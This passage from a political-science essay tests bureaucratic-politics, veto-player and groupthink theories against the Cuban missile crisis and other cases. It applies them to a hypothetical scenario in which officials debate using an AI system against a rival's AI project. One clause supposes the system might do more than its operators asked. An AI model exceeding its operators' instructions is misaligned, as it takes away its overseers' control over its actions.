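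Krasner thought the most important decision of the crisis was to reject both diplomacy and doing nothing, which only Kennedy had the authority to do. Allison had argued that Kennedy's political position left him no real choice. Krasner replied that another president might have accepted the political damage, so the explanation had to include Kennedy's own values. He also worried that Model III gave leaders an excuse, since voters cannot sensibly punish a president for the acts of a government nobody controls, though this worry is not evidence that the model is wrong.

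Robert Art, another early critic, went further in 1973. Bendor and Hammond quote his argument that disagreement among senior advisers gives a president considerable freedom to choose. If Art was right, such a split strengthens a leader who already knows what he or she wants. Art also pointed out that advisers often share an outlook, which leaves little to bargain over. When the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic, advisers unanimously supported using force once they realized that nothing less would work.

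Bendor and Hammond distinguish two sources of disagreement, and the difference matters for delay. People may have different goals, or they may share a goal but hold different beliefs about how to reach it. Different goals lead to bargaining, while different beliefs lead first to attempts at persuasion, since nobody needs to give anything up if the evidence can settle the question. Bendor and Hammond found few signs of bargaining, such as trading favours or splitting the difference, in the ExComm. They also point out that the blockade became the option Kennedy preferred, which makes it a poor example of an outcome nobody chose. It had been nobody's first choice on Tuesday, but Kennedy favoured it by Thursday. Allison's evidence seems to fit persuasion at least as well as bargaining.

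Their complaint that the model is too loose is harder to answer. Allison allows a player's stand to depend on office, personality, friendships, past commitments and metabolism, so almost any stand is consistent with the theory. He also says little about how hierarchy affects the bargaining, although most of the players are subordinates of the same person.

Krasner conceded that departments can make policy when the president isn't paying attention, that a president short of time may have to take the options on offer, and that even Kennedy had trouble controlling how the navy ran the blockade. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found a similar division of influence in a later case. President George H. W. Bush made the main choices himself, including the goal of driving Iraq out of Kuwait rather than just protecting Saudi Arabia. The armed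 services had more influence over targets and weapons. Rivalry among the services faded during the crisis and returned afterwards, even though they were fighting over a shrinking budget. This counts against Allison and Morton Halperin's claim that crises make such rivalry worse.

Defenders of Model III have mostly replied by narrowing it. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, proposed that it applies only when a group makes the decision, no member is powerful enough to settle the matter alone, and the members disagree. By these conditions, the missile crisis was a bad example because Kennedy could decide alone and did. Hoyt wanted researchers to look for cases that met all three conditions instead of abandoning the theory. In the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Philip Zelikow maintained that office strongly influences a person's stand but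 does not determine it.

### Testing the claim about offices

*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes 1994) tests Model III on a case where it should succeed. US Navy officers belong to informal "unions" of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, which compete for money and promotion. The chief of naval operations, the navy's top officer, comes from one of these unions and has great influence over what the navy buys. If office and background shape policy, aircraft should get a larger share of the budget when the chief is an aviator.

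To find out, Rhodes used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It had the form

aircraft share = a + b₁A + b₂S + b₃W + b₄t + error.

A is 1 in years when an aviator was chief and 0 otherwise, S does the same for a submariner, W marks years of war, and t counts the years to allow for a long-term trend. Model III implies that b₁ should be positive. In 33 budgets, from 1956 to 1988, Rhodes found no significant effect of the chief's union. Only the trend was significant, as aircraft's share gradually fell.

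Admiral Elmo Zumwalt's record fits the theory especially poorly. Zumwalt, a surface sailor, wrote that he had corrected his predecessors' excessive spending on aviation. But aircraft received an average of 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under him and 35.5 per cent under the three chiefs before him, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rhodes also found that the navy did not build more submarines under chiefs who were submariners. It did build fewer surface warships under them, but these chiefs all served late in the period, so their influence is hard to separate from other changes.

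Thirty-three budgets are too few to rule out a small effect. Even so, the failure of Allison's rule here should count heavily against it, because he had said it worked best on budgets and purchases, and Art had agreed that departments were most likely to get their way on such "bread and butter" matters. Rhodes thought shared ideas about what a navy was for explained the spending better than the interests of the officers in charge did.

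Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, tested the rule on crises. He used automated text analysis and close reading to measure the advice in 5,400 texts from American Cold War deliberations. State Department officials were as likely as Defense Department officials to recommend aggressive military action. But Schub argues that officials' positions affect what they know. State Department officials said more about an adversary's politics, such as its resolve and internal divisions, and expressed more uncertainty, because politics is harder to observe than tanks and missiles.

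One could reply that a department's interests depend on the situation. Marsh and Jones (2017), whose work Schub discusses, used competing interests within the State Department to explain why Hillary Clinton often took hawkish positions as secretary of state. Schub objects that if researchers can work out a department's interests only after hearing its advice, no evidence could count against the theory. That objection seems right. Schub's version of the rule predicts less than Allison's did, but it has held up in a large test.

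### How the system around a leader affects mistakes

If officials know different things, the quality of a decision depends on whether their knowledge reaches the leader and whether anyone checks it. Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), reviewed in Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025), classifies national security institutions by how well they let the leader search for information and how much access the bureaucracies have to it.

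In an *integrated* system, defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials deliberate together and can correct one another. In a *siloed* system, each organization reports to the leader but has no regular way to check what the others say. A *fragmented* system keeps officials out of the decision, so they have little reason to gather useful information. Jost also describes a *dictatorial* type, which is rare and which he discusses only briefly.

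In Jost's dataset of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015, leaders with integrated institutions were more likely to achieve their goals in international crises, and the type of institution predicted results better than whether the country was a democracy. His case studies suggest why. In 1962, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined defence officials in favour of civilian advisers before escalating a border dispute with China. Pakistan had a siloed system in 1999, when its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved an operation at Kargil without the means to judge the army's advice. President Lyndon Johnson moved decisions on Vietnam from the National Security Council to informal Tuesday lunches.

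Leaders accept worse advice because good advisory systems can be politically dangerous to them. Well-informed officials who meet regularly are better placed to embarrass a leader or, in some countries, to organize a coup. The statistical result is harder to interpret because leaders who distrust their officials may also do badly for other reasons.

Mastro finds Jost's argument convincing but doubts that officials' information is as complete as it implies. Organizations can interpret the same evidence differently, and leaders can reject accurate reports that contradict what they already believe. She also notes that it is unclear which kinds of bureaucracy gather information fastest, or how much information is enough. Jost's work therefore supports including more people if the aim is to avoid a mistake, but it doesn't show how much this slows the decision.

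### The half-measure

The seven players in the eight-week example have different stakes. The chief executive could lose the company's lead if the opportunity passes. The defence secretary may have to face the rival eventually and might prefer to do so before it gets stronger. These two are the most likely to support using the system. The board worries about lawsuits and the survival of the company, and the safety chief would take the blame if the system did more than its operators asked. The cloud provider's data centres would be obvious targets for retaliation. The intelligence chief may have sources inside the rival's project that the operation would expose. These four would probably want to wait or refuse, while the president would want to keep both options open.

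These predictions are guesses, and the results from the navy and the Cold War suggest that some of the seven would act in ways nobody expected. Schub's findings support a safer prediction. Because none of the seven is a diplomat, the discussion may lack the person most likely to ask how the rival's government would react and to admit how uncertain the answer is. The system is also siloed in Jost's sense, because the safety chief reports to the chief executive, the intelligence chief reports to the president, and neither has a regular way to question the other.

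Suppose the deadline is close and three of the players settle the plan piece by piece in separate meetings, with the majority winning each time.

| | When to start | How large | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Now | Full scale | Nothing |
| Defence secretary | Now | Small | An automatic full-scale run |
| Safety chief | After another month of tests | Small | Nothing |
| Majority | Now | Small | Nothing |

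All three officials have sensible reasons. The chief executive wants to do everything at once, the defence secretary wants a trial followed by the real operation, and the safety chief wants a trial that commits nobody to more. Each wins two of the three arguments, and they approve a small run that starts at once and has no follow-up, which none of them would have proposed.

Everyone involved might have preferred doing nothing to, for example, a three-week halt. That would be only about 6 per cent of the year-long halt the engineers thought possible. Once warned, the rival would also start to fix the weakness, so the opportunity might close well before the eight weeks are up.

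The blockade of Cuba was also a middle option, but it could succeed as a warning. Krasner points out that the blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island, and that the Soviet Union removed them because of what the blockade meant. In the AI example, a warning mostly helps the rival. The warning would be useful only if the rival's government feared a second, larger run and agreed to stop, and nobody has authorized a second run.

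A good test might bring officials closer together if they disagree only about the chance of success, but it won't make the cloud provider less worried about its buildings. If the president treats that kind of dispute as a technical question and orders another study, the study will use up time without changing anyone's stand.

### When a leader could prevent the split

A determined president could keep the plan intact by insisting that advisers present complete plans and choosing one. The president would have to follow the matter closely and have a preference before the deadline. Kennedy had one by the third day, and after that the division among his advisers did him little harm. A president still undecided in the seventh week is much more likely to accept whatever the others can agree on.

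The president also needs authority over the people involved, and in this the example differs from 1962. Krasner's argument about appointment and dismissal applies to the defence secretary and the intelligence chief, but the other four do not owe their jobs to the president. The chief executive could impose a plan on the safety chief, but the board could then dismiss the chief executive. Unless the president has the formal power to compel the company, nobody can settle the matter alone. Hoyt thought the missile crisis did not meet this condition, so Model III may describe this decision better than it described Kennedy's.

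## How much delay does each person who can say no add?

If nobody can decide alone, any plan to use the AI system needs several people's consent. According to the main political theory of vetoes, their effects on the decision differ, because some of them make no difference while a single person in the wrong position can rule out every plan.

### Who has to agree

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed comparing governments by who has to agree before a policy can change. He called each such person or group a *veto player*. Political scientists had previously compared governments one feature at a time, such as presidents against parliaments, or two-party systems against systems with many parties. In the United States, a law needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. In much of western Europe, it needs the agreement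 of every party in the governing coalition. Italy and the United States have different kinds of government and different party systems, but Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, groups them together because both have many veto players. The United Kingdom and Greece have one each.

The *winset* of an existing policy is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to it. Tsebelis uses its size to measure how easily the policy can change. If the winset is empty, the policy stays as it is. If it is small, only small changes can pass, and the players may not bother with those if reaching agreement takes any effort. A large winset makes change possible but doesn't guarantee it, since even a ruler who needs nobody's agreement may choose to keep the existing policy.

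### Five players on a line

The eight-week example is easier to analyse if plans differ only in how far they restrain the rival's project. Let inaction be 0 on a line, with higher numbers for longer or more thorough halts. Each player has an *ideal point*, the plan they like best, and prefers plans closer to it. Suppose the chief executive's ideal point is 8, the president's is 6 and the board's is 3. These numbers are made up, and the example also assumes that all three can refuse. The defence secretary and the intelligence chief have no veto here because the president can overrule them.

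The board will accept any plan between 0 and 6, since 6 is just as far from 3 as inaction is. Likewise, the president will accept anything up to 12 and the chief executive anything up to 16. All three therefore prefer any plan between 0 and 6 to inaction, and this range is called the winset.

Suppose the plan also needs the safety chief's agreement, and the safety chief's ideal point is 1. The safety chief will accept nothing above 2, so the winset shrinks to the range from 0 to 2. The cloud provider's ideal point is 0, so it already has exactly what it wants. If its agreement is necessary too, the winset is empty and the plan stalls, even though the other four would all prefer a plan at 1 to doing nothing.

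The president's veto, by contrast, rules out no additional plans. Any plan that both the board at 3 and the chief executive at 8 prefer to inaction is also better than inaction for anyone whose ideal point lies between theirs. Tsebelis calls this *absorption*. Giving vetoes to a dozen more officials with ideal points between 3 and 8 would not rule out any more plans.

Researchers therefore often measure the distance between the two most extreme veto players instead of counting the players. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, gives the example of five players who want to spend 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 per cent of national income on social programmes. The distance is 4 percentage points, and the three players in the middle don't affect it.

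The distance between players can be misleading when they all want to move in the same direction. An official at 12 would be further from the board than the chief executive is, but the board's limit of 6 would still apply. In this example, the range of plans everyone would accept depends only on how close the most reluctant player is to inaction. Three more enthusiasts could join the list of approvers without ruling out any plans, though a single added sceptic could rule out all of them.

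### A divided board

So far the board has counted as a single player. Suppose instead that it has five directors, with ideal points of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the board needs three votes, the director at 3 decides, and the board accepts anything up to 6, as before. If it needs four, the director at 2 decides and the limit falls to 4. If it needs all five, the director at 1 decides and the limit falls to 2. Five directors who all had an ideal point of 3 would accept anything up to 6 under any of these rules. Disagreement among directors therefore matters more when the board needs more than a simple majority.

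Under simple majority rule, disagreement within a group can make a change easier to approve when the plan has more than one part. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, explains that a divided group can form different majorities for different packages. Directors who care about both the length of the halt and the legal risk might therefore approve a small change that a director in the middle of the group, deciding alone, would refuse. Tsebelis thinks this is why Bill Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed but Congress later passed smaller changes.

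Absences can also increase the share of those present who must agree. When a rule requires a majority of all members and a third are away, three quarters of those present must agree. If half are away, everyone present must. This caused the European Parliament enough trouble that its leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays. A board meeting called at a few hours' notice could have the same problem, so hurrying the vote might make approval less likely.

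### The power to propose

The winset contains every plan that could pass, but which one passes depends on who proposes it. Tsebelis considers a take-it-or-leave-it offer, where the proposer picks their favorite among the plans the others will accept. If only the chief executive, the president and the board must agree, a chief executive making the offer would propose a plan just under 6, while the board would propose 3. If the safety chief must also agree, the chief executive can get no more than about 2, and a safety chief making the offer would choose 1. The proposer's advantage shrinks with the winset and disappears when nothing can pass.

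Tsebelis argues that the American Congress has more influence over legislation than the president for this reason. Congress writes the bill, and the president can only sign or veto it. In the eight-week example, the chief executive's engineers are probably the only people who can design a workable plan. The president could ask for a different plan, but would have to wait for the same engineers to produce it.

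### When inaction gets worse

The example has so far kept the outcome of inaction at 0. This is realistic in some cases, such as when a country's law carries over last year's budget if parliament fails to pass a new one. But here the rival keeps working. Suppose its progress moves the outcome of inaction from 0 to −4, so that doing nothing leaves the rival far less restrained than it was at the start. This changes the winset even though the players' ideal points stay the same.

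| Players who must agree | Winset with inaction at 0 | Winset with inaction at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (8), president (6), board (3) | 0 to 6 | −4 to 10 |
| The same three and the safety chief (1) | 0 to 2 | −4 to 6 |
| The same four and the cloud provider (0) | Empty | −4 to 4 |

The cloud provider has blocked everything until now. It would still like to keep the rival exactly where it was, at 0, but doing nothing no longer achieves that. A plan at 3 is now closer to what it wants than inaction is, so it will agree to one. If inaction is at s, and the most reluctant player's ideal point is m, the winset runs from s to 2m − s. Its width is

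2(m − s),

so every point by which inaction worsens adds two points to the range of plans that can pass.

Tsebelis recognized that inaction does not always preserve the present situation. In 1995 he wrote that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", and that a government needs to be able to decide when the default is harmful. But he kept the familiar term and built most of his analysis on a fixed status quo. Jahn concedes that a shifting status quo is a weakness of the theory, and changes in the economy or the population shift it all the time.

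A worsening status quo ends a stall only if the person blocking the plan knows about it and dislikes it. If the intelligence estimate is late, the cloud provider may still think inaction is at 0 and keep refusing after its own interests have changed. A provider that also sold computing power to the rival might be happy to see the rival catch up.

By this calculation, the chief executive also has a reason to stall. Suppose the outcome of inaction worsens by half a point a week, and the chief executive makes the only proposal. The cloud provider will accept at most 0.5 after one week, 2 after four weeks, and 4 after eight weeks. A chief executive who wants 8 does best by waiting until the last possible day, but risks the opportunity closing a day early and leaving everyone with −4. Reluctant players, by contrast, should want to agree on something small in the first week.

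### How long does a yes take?

The winset shows whether a plan can pass, but not how long the decision will take. A small winset might even speed up the decision, because the players have little to argue about. With a large one, they could spend weeks haggling, since the chief executive wants a plan near 6 and the board wants one near 3, although both prefer either plan to nothing.

Tsebelis deliberately left time out of his general theory. In an earlier book about parliaments with two chambers, he and Jeannette Money had assumed that politicians prefer a deal today to the same deal tomorrow. They found that the British House of Lords, which could delay many bills but not veto them, sometimes killed a bill by holding it up until an election. The House of Commons might have to make concessions to pass a bill in time. Tsebelis admits that his general theory cannot explain this, because it gives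 no influence to a chamber without a veto.

Delay matters a great deal when a decision has a deadline. If the opportunity lasts eight weeks, anyone who can delay the decision for nine can in practice veto it. Even without the right to refuse, the safety chief could do this by insisting on one more month of tests, and then another.

A rough calculation shows how the time might add up. Suppose a plan needs five approvals and each takes three days on average. If the approvers take turns, they need 15 days. If they all start at once, they finish when the slowest one does. Assume that the times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers come quickly but a few take much longer. The average wait for all five is then

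3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 6.9 days.

The fractions arise because, on average, the first of five people working at the same time answers after three fifths of a day, the second three quarters of a day later, and so on. A sixth approver would add three days if people reviewed in sequence, but only half a day if they reviewed in parallel.

Approvers can also refuse. If each of the five has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The last column of the next table assumes that they decide one at a time, that any refusal sends the plan back to the first approver, and that revising it takes no time.

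| Approvers | Days in sequence | Days in parallel | Chance that all agree | Days in sequence, restarting after each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 80% | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.5 | 51% | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.9 | 33% | 31 |
| 7 | 21 | 7.8 | 21% | 57 |

With seven approvers and restarts, the average is slightly more than eight weeks, even though each person takes only three days and usually says yes. The inputs are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Extra approvers add little time if they work in parallel, but a lot if each waits for the previous one and any objection restarts the process.

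The weakest assumption here is that the five people decide independently. If they all relied on the same intelligence estimate, they would tend to agree or refuse together, and the chance of unanimous approval could be as high as 80 per cent. Absorption also raises that chance. If the chief executive and the board have both said yes, the president in the example is certain to agree, and asking adds only the time it takes to get an answer.

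### Tests on laws, taxes and budgets

Most tests of the theory count government actions. Tsebelis compared the number of important labour laws in sixteen European countries with the ideological distance between the veto players in each government, and found that governments whose veto players were further apart passed fewer such laws. The result held after he controlled for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from the one before. Tsebelis also reports that countries with many veto players passed more laws overall but that most of these were minor, which is the pattern small winsets should produce.

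The labour-law result is fragile. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that the most divided government passed only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. He adds that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these had lasted a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws.

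Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger studied how other rich countries responded when the United States' 1986 tax reform put pressure on them to lower their own rates. Countries with a single veto player cut business taxes and top personal rates more deeply than countries with several. Ganghof doubts that vetoes explain the difference. The Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made large cuts although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich, so the American reform had probably changed their minds about what tax cuts would achieve. But if it changed minds in so many countries, it should also have brought coalition partners closer together, and the number of veto players would then matter much less. Australia also had a Senate that could have vetoed the cuts.

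Ganghof's point suggests another way a stall could end in the eight-week example. News of the rival's progress might persuade the cloud provider that restraining the rival is a good idea in itself, and the provider would then accept a larger plan than the model predicts.

Tsebelis cites Kathleen Bawn's study of German budgets in support. When the Social Democrats joined the government in 1966, spending on the programmes they favoured rose significantly. In 1969 they became the main party in a new coalition, but their partner wanted to reduce spending, and it stayed level. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing budget patterns. Italy continued to run large deficits and Switzerland small ones. This is good evidence for Tsebelis because Switzerland contradicts a competing theory that many veto players cause high deficits.

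The nearest thing to evidence about speed comes from the European Union. Until 1987, the Council of Ministers, where the national governments vote, normally decided by unanimity. The Single European Act then let a large majority decide, and within five years the members had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The new rule surely helped, but the governments had also just signed a treaty to create a single market, so they were presumably keen to finish it.

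Together, the studies make it likely that veto players with very different aims make big changes rarer. But none of them measured how long a decision took, and we can infer almost nothing about how a board would spend eight weeks from a country passing one fewer labour law over several years.

### Whose veto is real?

Ganghof complains more broadly that researchers have too much freedom in deciding who the veto players are. In one study of pension reform, the British government made concessions even though it seemed to have no veto players to satisfy. The study then divided the government into several players, which made it possible to explain the concessions by vetoes.

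Tsebelis also had to explain an awkward finding by David Mayhew, that the United States passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replied that the Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a bill, so nearly every major law needs support from both parties anyway. That explanation is convincing because anyone can check that the rule exists. The explanation of the pension case is less convincing because nobody had identified the extra veto players before using them to defend the theory.

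An analyst of the AI decision would face the same temptation to decide who had a veto after seeing the outcome. Tsebelis mostly counts institutions and parties, and leaves out influential ministers and army officers because their power varies from one country to another. The safety chief and the cloud provider resemble the people he leaves out. If the plan stalled, the analyst could say that the safety chief had a veto, and if it went ahead, that the safety chief never had one. To make a real prediction, the analyst would have to name the veto players in advance and show what each could withhold.

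Preferences are just as hard to identify, because researchers cannot observe them directly and often infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Ganghof also distinguishes between the results people want and the policies they support. German politicians and constitutional judges both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the politicians also had to consider budgets and elections, so the two groups often supported different tax laws. Similarly, everyone in the eight-week example might want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about which policy to support. An analyst who gave them all similar ideal points because they shared that goal would miss the disagreement.

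Ganghof doubts that Tsebelis's labour-law test could have counted against the theory. The test relied on experts' rough placement of parties on a left-right scale, and he suspects that researchers would have blamed the scale if the result had gone the other way.

Two players with the same ideal point may also differ in how easy they are to satisfy. Opposition parties can lose votes by helping a government succeed, so they may refuse a deal that improves on the status quo. Ganghof measures this with a *sacrifice ratio*, the greatest distance a player will accept between their ideal point and the final plan, divided by the distance between their ideal point and inaction. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of 1.

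Suppose the directors worry about lawsuits, which lowers the board's ratio to 0.6. With inaction at 0, the board will now accept only plans within 1.8 points of its ideal of 3, from 1.2 to 4.8. It would reject a small trial at 1, the safety chief's favourite, because the benefit isn't worth the blame. The first four players would then have a winset from 1.2 to 2 instead of 0 to 2. The ratio can also exceed 1. A small party that badly wants to stay in government may accept a policy slightly worse than the status quo, and a safety chief who badly wants to keep the job might do the same.

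### Vetoes that nobody uses

A player with a clear right to refuse and a reason to do so may still vote yes. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, examined 48 proposals that the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent to the Council of Ministers. Experts had estimated what each government wanted, how much it cared and what would happen if the proposal failed. König and Junge used these estimates to work out how each government should have voted if it considered each proposal separately.

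Under the unanimity rule, where a single vote against could block a proposal, the model predicted 47 votes against, but governments cast none. Across all 48 proposals, it predicted 176 votes against, while only 14 of the 719 recorded votes were against. König and Junge note that the model predicted about three quarters of the votes correctly, but guessing "yes" every time would have been correct 98 per cent of the time.

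All 48 proposals eventually passed, so the sample excludes any that governments blocked early. It still contains many votes in which a government appears to have given up something it could have kept. König and Junge offer two explanations. The Commission tends to propose things that most governments already want, and governments trade, accepting a proposal they dislike in return for support on another.

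To test the second idea, König and Junge combined each proposal with up to nine others from the same policy area or period, using 1,000 random combinations of each size. Predicted support rose quickly after only a few proposals were linked. Support did not rise when they replaced the governments' positions with random ones. The simulation shows that beneficial trades were available, but not that governments made them.

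*A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) similarly found that the Council and the European Parliament had rarely used their power to veto the EU's more detailed rules. The power may still have influenced the bargaining beforehand, so the lack of vetoes could mean either that the power had no effect or that the Commission had already removed whatever would have provoked one.

Trading is harder in the eight-week example because the seven players face one decision that may never come up again, while governments in the Council meet repeatedly and can return a favour later. The players could still offer money or promises. A plan at 1 would leave the cloud provider one point worse off than inaction at 0, but it might agree if the president promised to protect its data centres and pay for any damage, provided that it valued the promise at more than one point. Tsebelis leaves such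 payments out of his theory because almost any outcome becomes possible once players can make them. That is reasonable when comparing whole countries, but it makes an empty winset weaker evidence of a lasting stall than it seems. Even if a payment could end the stall, negotiating it would take time.

### Getting round a veto

A leader who cannot win a veto player's consent may be able to avoid needing it by changing the procedure. When the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign measures from a government of his political opponents, the government passed them through parliament as ordinary laws, which he had no power to veto.

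Some leaders can act alone by decree. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009), in *Veto players in presidential regimes*, call someone whose approval is enough to change policy a *decisive player*. Suppose a system has veto players V₁ to Vₙ and one decisive player D, and let each letter stand for the set of policies that player prefers to the status quo. The full set of possible changes is then

D ∪ (V₁ ∩ V₂ ∩ … ∩ Vₙ).

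A change can happen if the decisive player wants it or if all the veto players do. With inaction at 0, a president who could order the operation by decree could choose any plan up to 12, including the president's favourite, 6. The board, the safety chief and the cloud provider would no longer have the legal power to prevent it.

Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga simulated this with players scattered over a grid of 2,500 possible policies, and found that decree power was a key influence on how easily policy changed. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and studies of real presidents have had mixed results. One study they cite found that presidents with decree power were not significantly more likely to adopt free-market reforms, while another linked stronger presidential powers to lower tariffs.

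Their model concerns ordinary decrees, but leaders have the best excuse to use such powers in an emergency. However, an American president's emergency powers mostly block or restrict things, and it is far from clear that any would compel a company to run an unreleased AI system. Even a valid order would need people to carry it out, so the cloud provider might keep an informal veto as long as the operation depended on its data centres.

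People should be most tempted to bypass a veto when the winset is empty, because persuasion then cannot work. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Eppner and Ganghof argue that political elites with a strong incentive to control a veto-holding institution also have more reason to weaken or abolish it. Tsebelis argues that judges in a country with many veto players can reinterpret a law with little fear that politicians will overrule them, because at least one veto player will usually prefer the new interpretation and block its reversal. He thinks this helps to explain why the Supreme Court, and not Congress, led the way in ending school segregation.

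The same logic would protect an unauthorized AI operation. Suppose the chief executive starts one at 3 without asking anybody, and the company's rules say that only all five players together can call it off. The safety chief and the cloud provider would rather go back to 0. The chief executive, the president (whose ideal point is 6) and the board (whose ideal point is 3) would rather let the operation continue. The rule that had prevented anyone from starting an operation would now keep this one running, unless the cloud provider switched off the machines.

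## Does a close-knit group decide too soon?

Routines, bargaining and vetoes mostly make decisions late. A small group whose members trust one another can instead agree on a plan before anyone has examined it properly. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain how President Kennedy and some of the most talented people in American government approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Janis thought Kennedy's advisers had fallen into *groupthink*, in which members of a close-knit group want so badly to agree that they stop judging the alternatives realistically.

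### How agreement spoils a plan

Janis first published the theory of groupthink in 1971 and kept adding to it for a decade. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the later version as a chain of causes and effects that begins with cohesion, or how much the members value one another and the group. Janis considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Faults in the group's organization make groupthink more likely. The group may have little contact with outsiders, its leader may push a favourite option, it may lack a methodical way of working through problems, and its members may share the same background and beliefs. Stress also makes groupthink more likely, especially when members see little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan, or when recent failures have shaken their confidence.

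These conditions make members seek agreement, mostly without noticing. Janis thought victims of groupthink come to believe in a proposal because the leader or the majority supports it, whereas someone who fears punishment may keep quiet and still disagree. Janis listed eight symptoms. All but one of the examples below come from the Bay of Pigs.

| Symptom | Example from Janis |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The advisers thought they could hide America's role, even after news of the plan began to leak |
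| Rationalization | Someone asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing failed to bring North Vietnam to talks, and the answer was that four more weeks would do it |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright told the group about his misgivings, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force and that he could not put down an uprising |
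| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once instead of asking whether anyone shared it |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, objected strongly in a memorandum but only timidly in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held very different assumptions about the plan, but the discussions did not bring this out |
| Mindguards, who protect the group from unwelcome information | Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

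The symptoms lead to poor decisions. Members discuss only a few options, often just two, and don't think through everything they want to achieve. They stick with the favourite when they learn of new risks, and they don't ask whether an option they rejected could be fixed. They consult few experts and pay most attention to facts that support the plan. They also spend so little time on what might go wrong that they make no contingency plans.

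A group can also agree too soon to do nothing. Janis's examples include Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941. While Japan's aircraft carriers were on their way to attack the fleet, Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the navy had lost radio contact with them. Kimmel joked that they might be sailing round Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu.

### The same advisers in October 1962

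Janis used ExComm as an example of a group that avoided groupthink, although its membership was essentially the same as in 1961. He credited changes that Kennedy had made to the way his advisers worked, and recommended some of them to other leaders. For example, he suggested dividing a group into subgroups that meet separately and then argue out their differences. ExComm did something similar when it split into teams on 19 October. Janis also recommended a "second-chance" meeting, where members can reopen a decision they have nearly made. Supporters of the air strike created an unplanned one that same morning.

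The way that argument ended makes the contrast with 1961 less clear. Before the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push any further, because the president had made up his mind. Janis counts this as mindguarding. In 1962 Robert Kennedy stopped the revived argument in much the same way. The main difference is that by then the president had been hearing the case for a strike for three days.

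*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research (Esser, 1998), describes a 1989 reanalysis in which McCauley argued that ExComm made two decisions. The first, which he classed as groupthink, was a quick agreement that the United States needed a tough military response. ExComm then argued carefully about which response to choose. This account fits the history better than a single verdict on the whole crisis. But if Kennedy ruled out diplomacy himself, as Krasner argued, his advisers' quick agreement is weak evidence about cohesion.

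Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks ExComm's errors continued throughout the crisis. The members assumed that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba as part of a wider plot against West Berlin, but Qureshi argues that he was responding to the American missiles in Turkey and covert American operations against Cuba. She also points out that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, who wanted a peaceful settlement without a blockade, as an appeaser.

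The smear is better evidence of groupthink than the mistaken assumption, because people who read the same intelligence reports can come to share a false belief without groupthink. But ExComm seems to have punished Stevenson for dissenting without silencing him. He argued for diplomacy, whereas Schlesinger had mostly kept quiet.

Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs has also been challenged. Documents and memoirs released in the 25 years after he wrote suggest that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to protect his reputation. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) reports a similar suggestion by the researcher Kramer that the wish to keep political power may drive such decisions in government. If so, a franker discussion of the landing might not have changed Kennedy's mind, because the military details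 weren't his main concern.

*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) also emphasizes the group but describes a different process. It suggests that Kennedy's advisers, and later Nixon's, developed a "runaway norm" in which members competed to propose more extreme action against an enemy. It adds that the Nixon group came close to succeeding. A group might suppress every objection to a harmful plan and still carry it out, though Janis's theory can make groupthink look self-defeating because he mostly studied disasters.

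### What happens when researchers count the causes

McCauley checked for eight possible causes of groupthink in Janis's cases. Esser gives the totals.

| Decision | Causes present, out of eight | Classed as groupthink? |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Yes |
| Escalation in Vietnam | 6 | Yes |
| Missile crisis: respond with force | 6 | Yes |
| Bay of Pigs invasion | 5 | Yes |
| Invasion of North Korea | 5 | Yes |
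| Missile crisis: choose the blockade | 5 | No |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | No |
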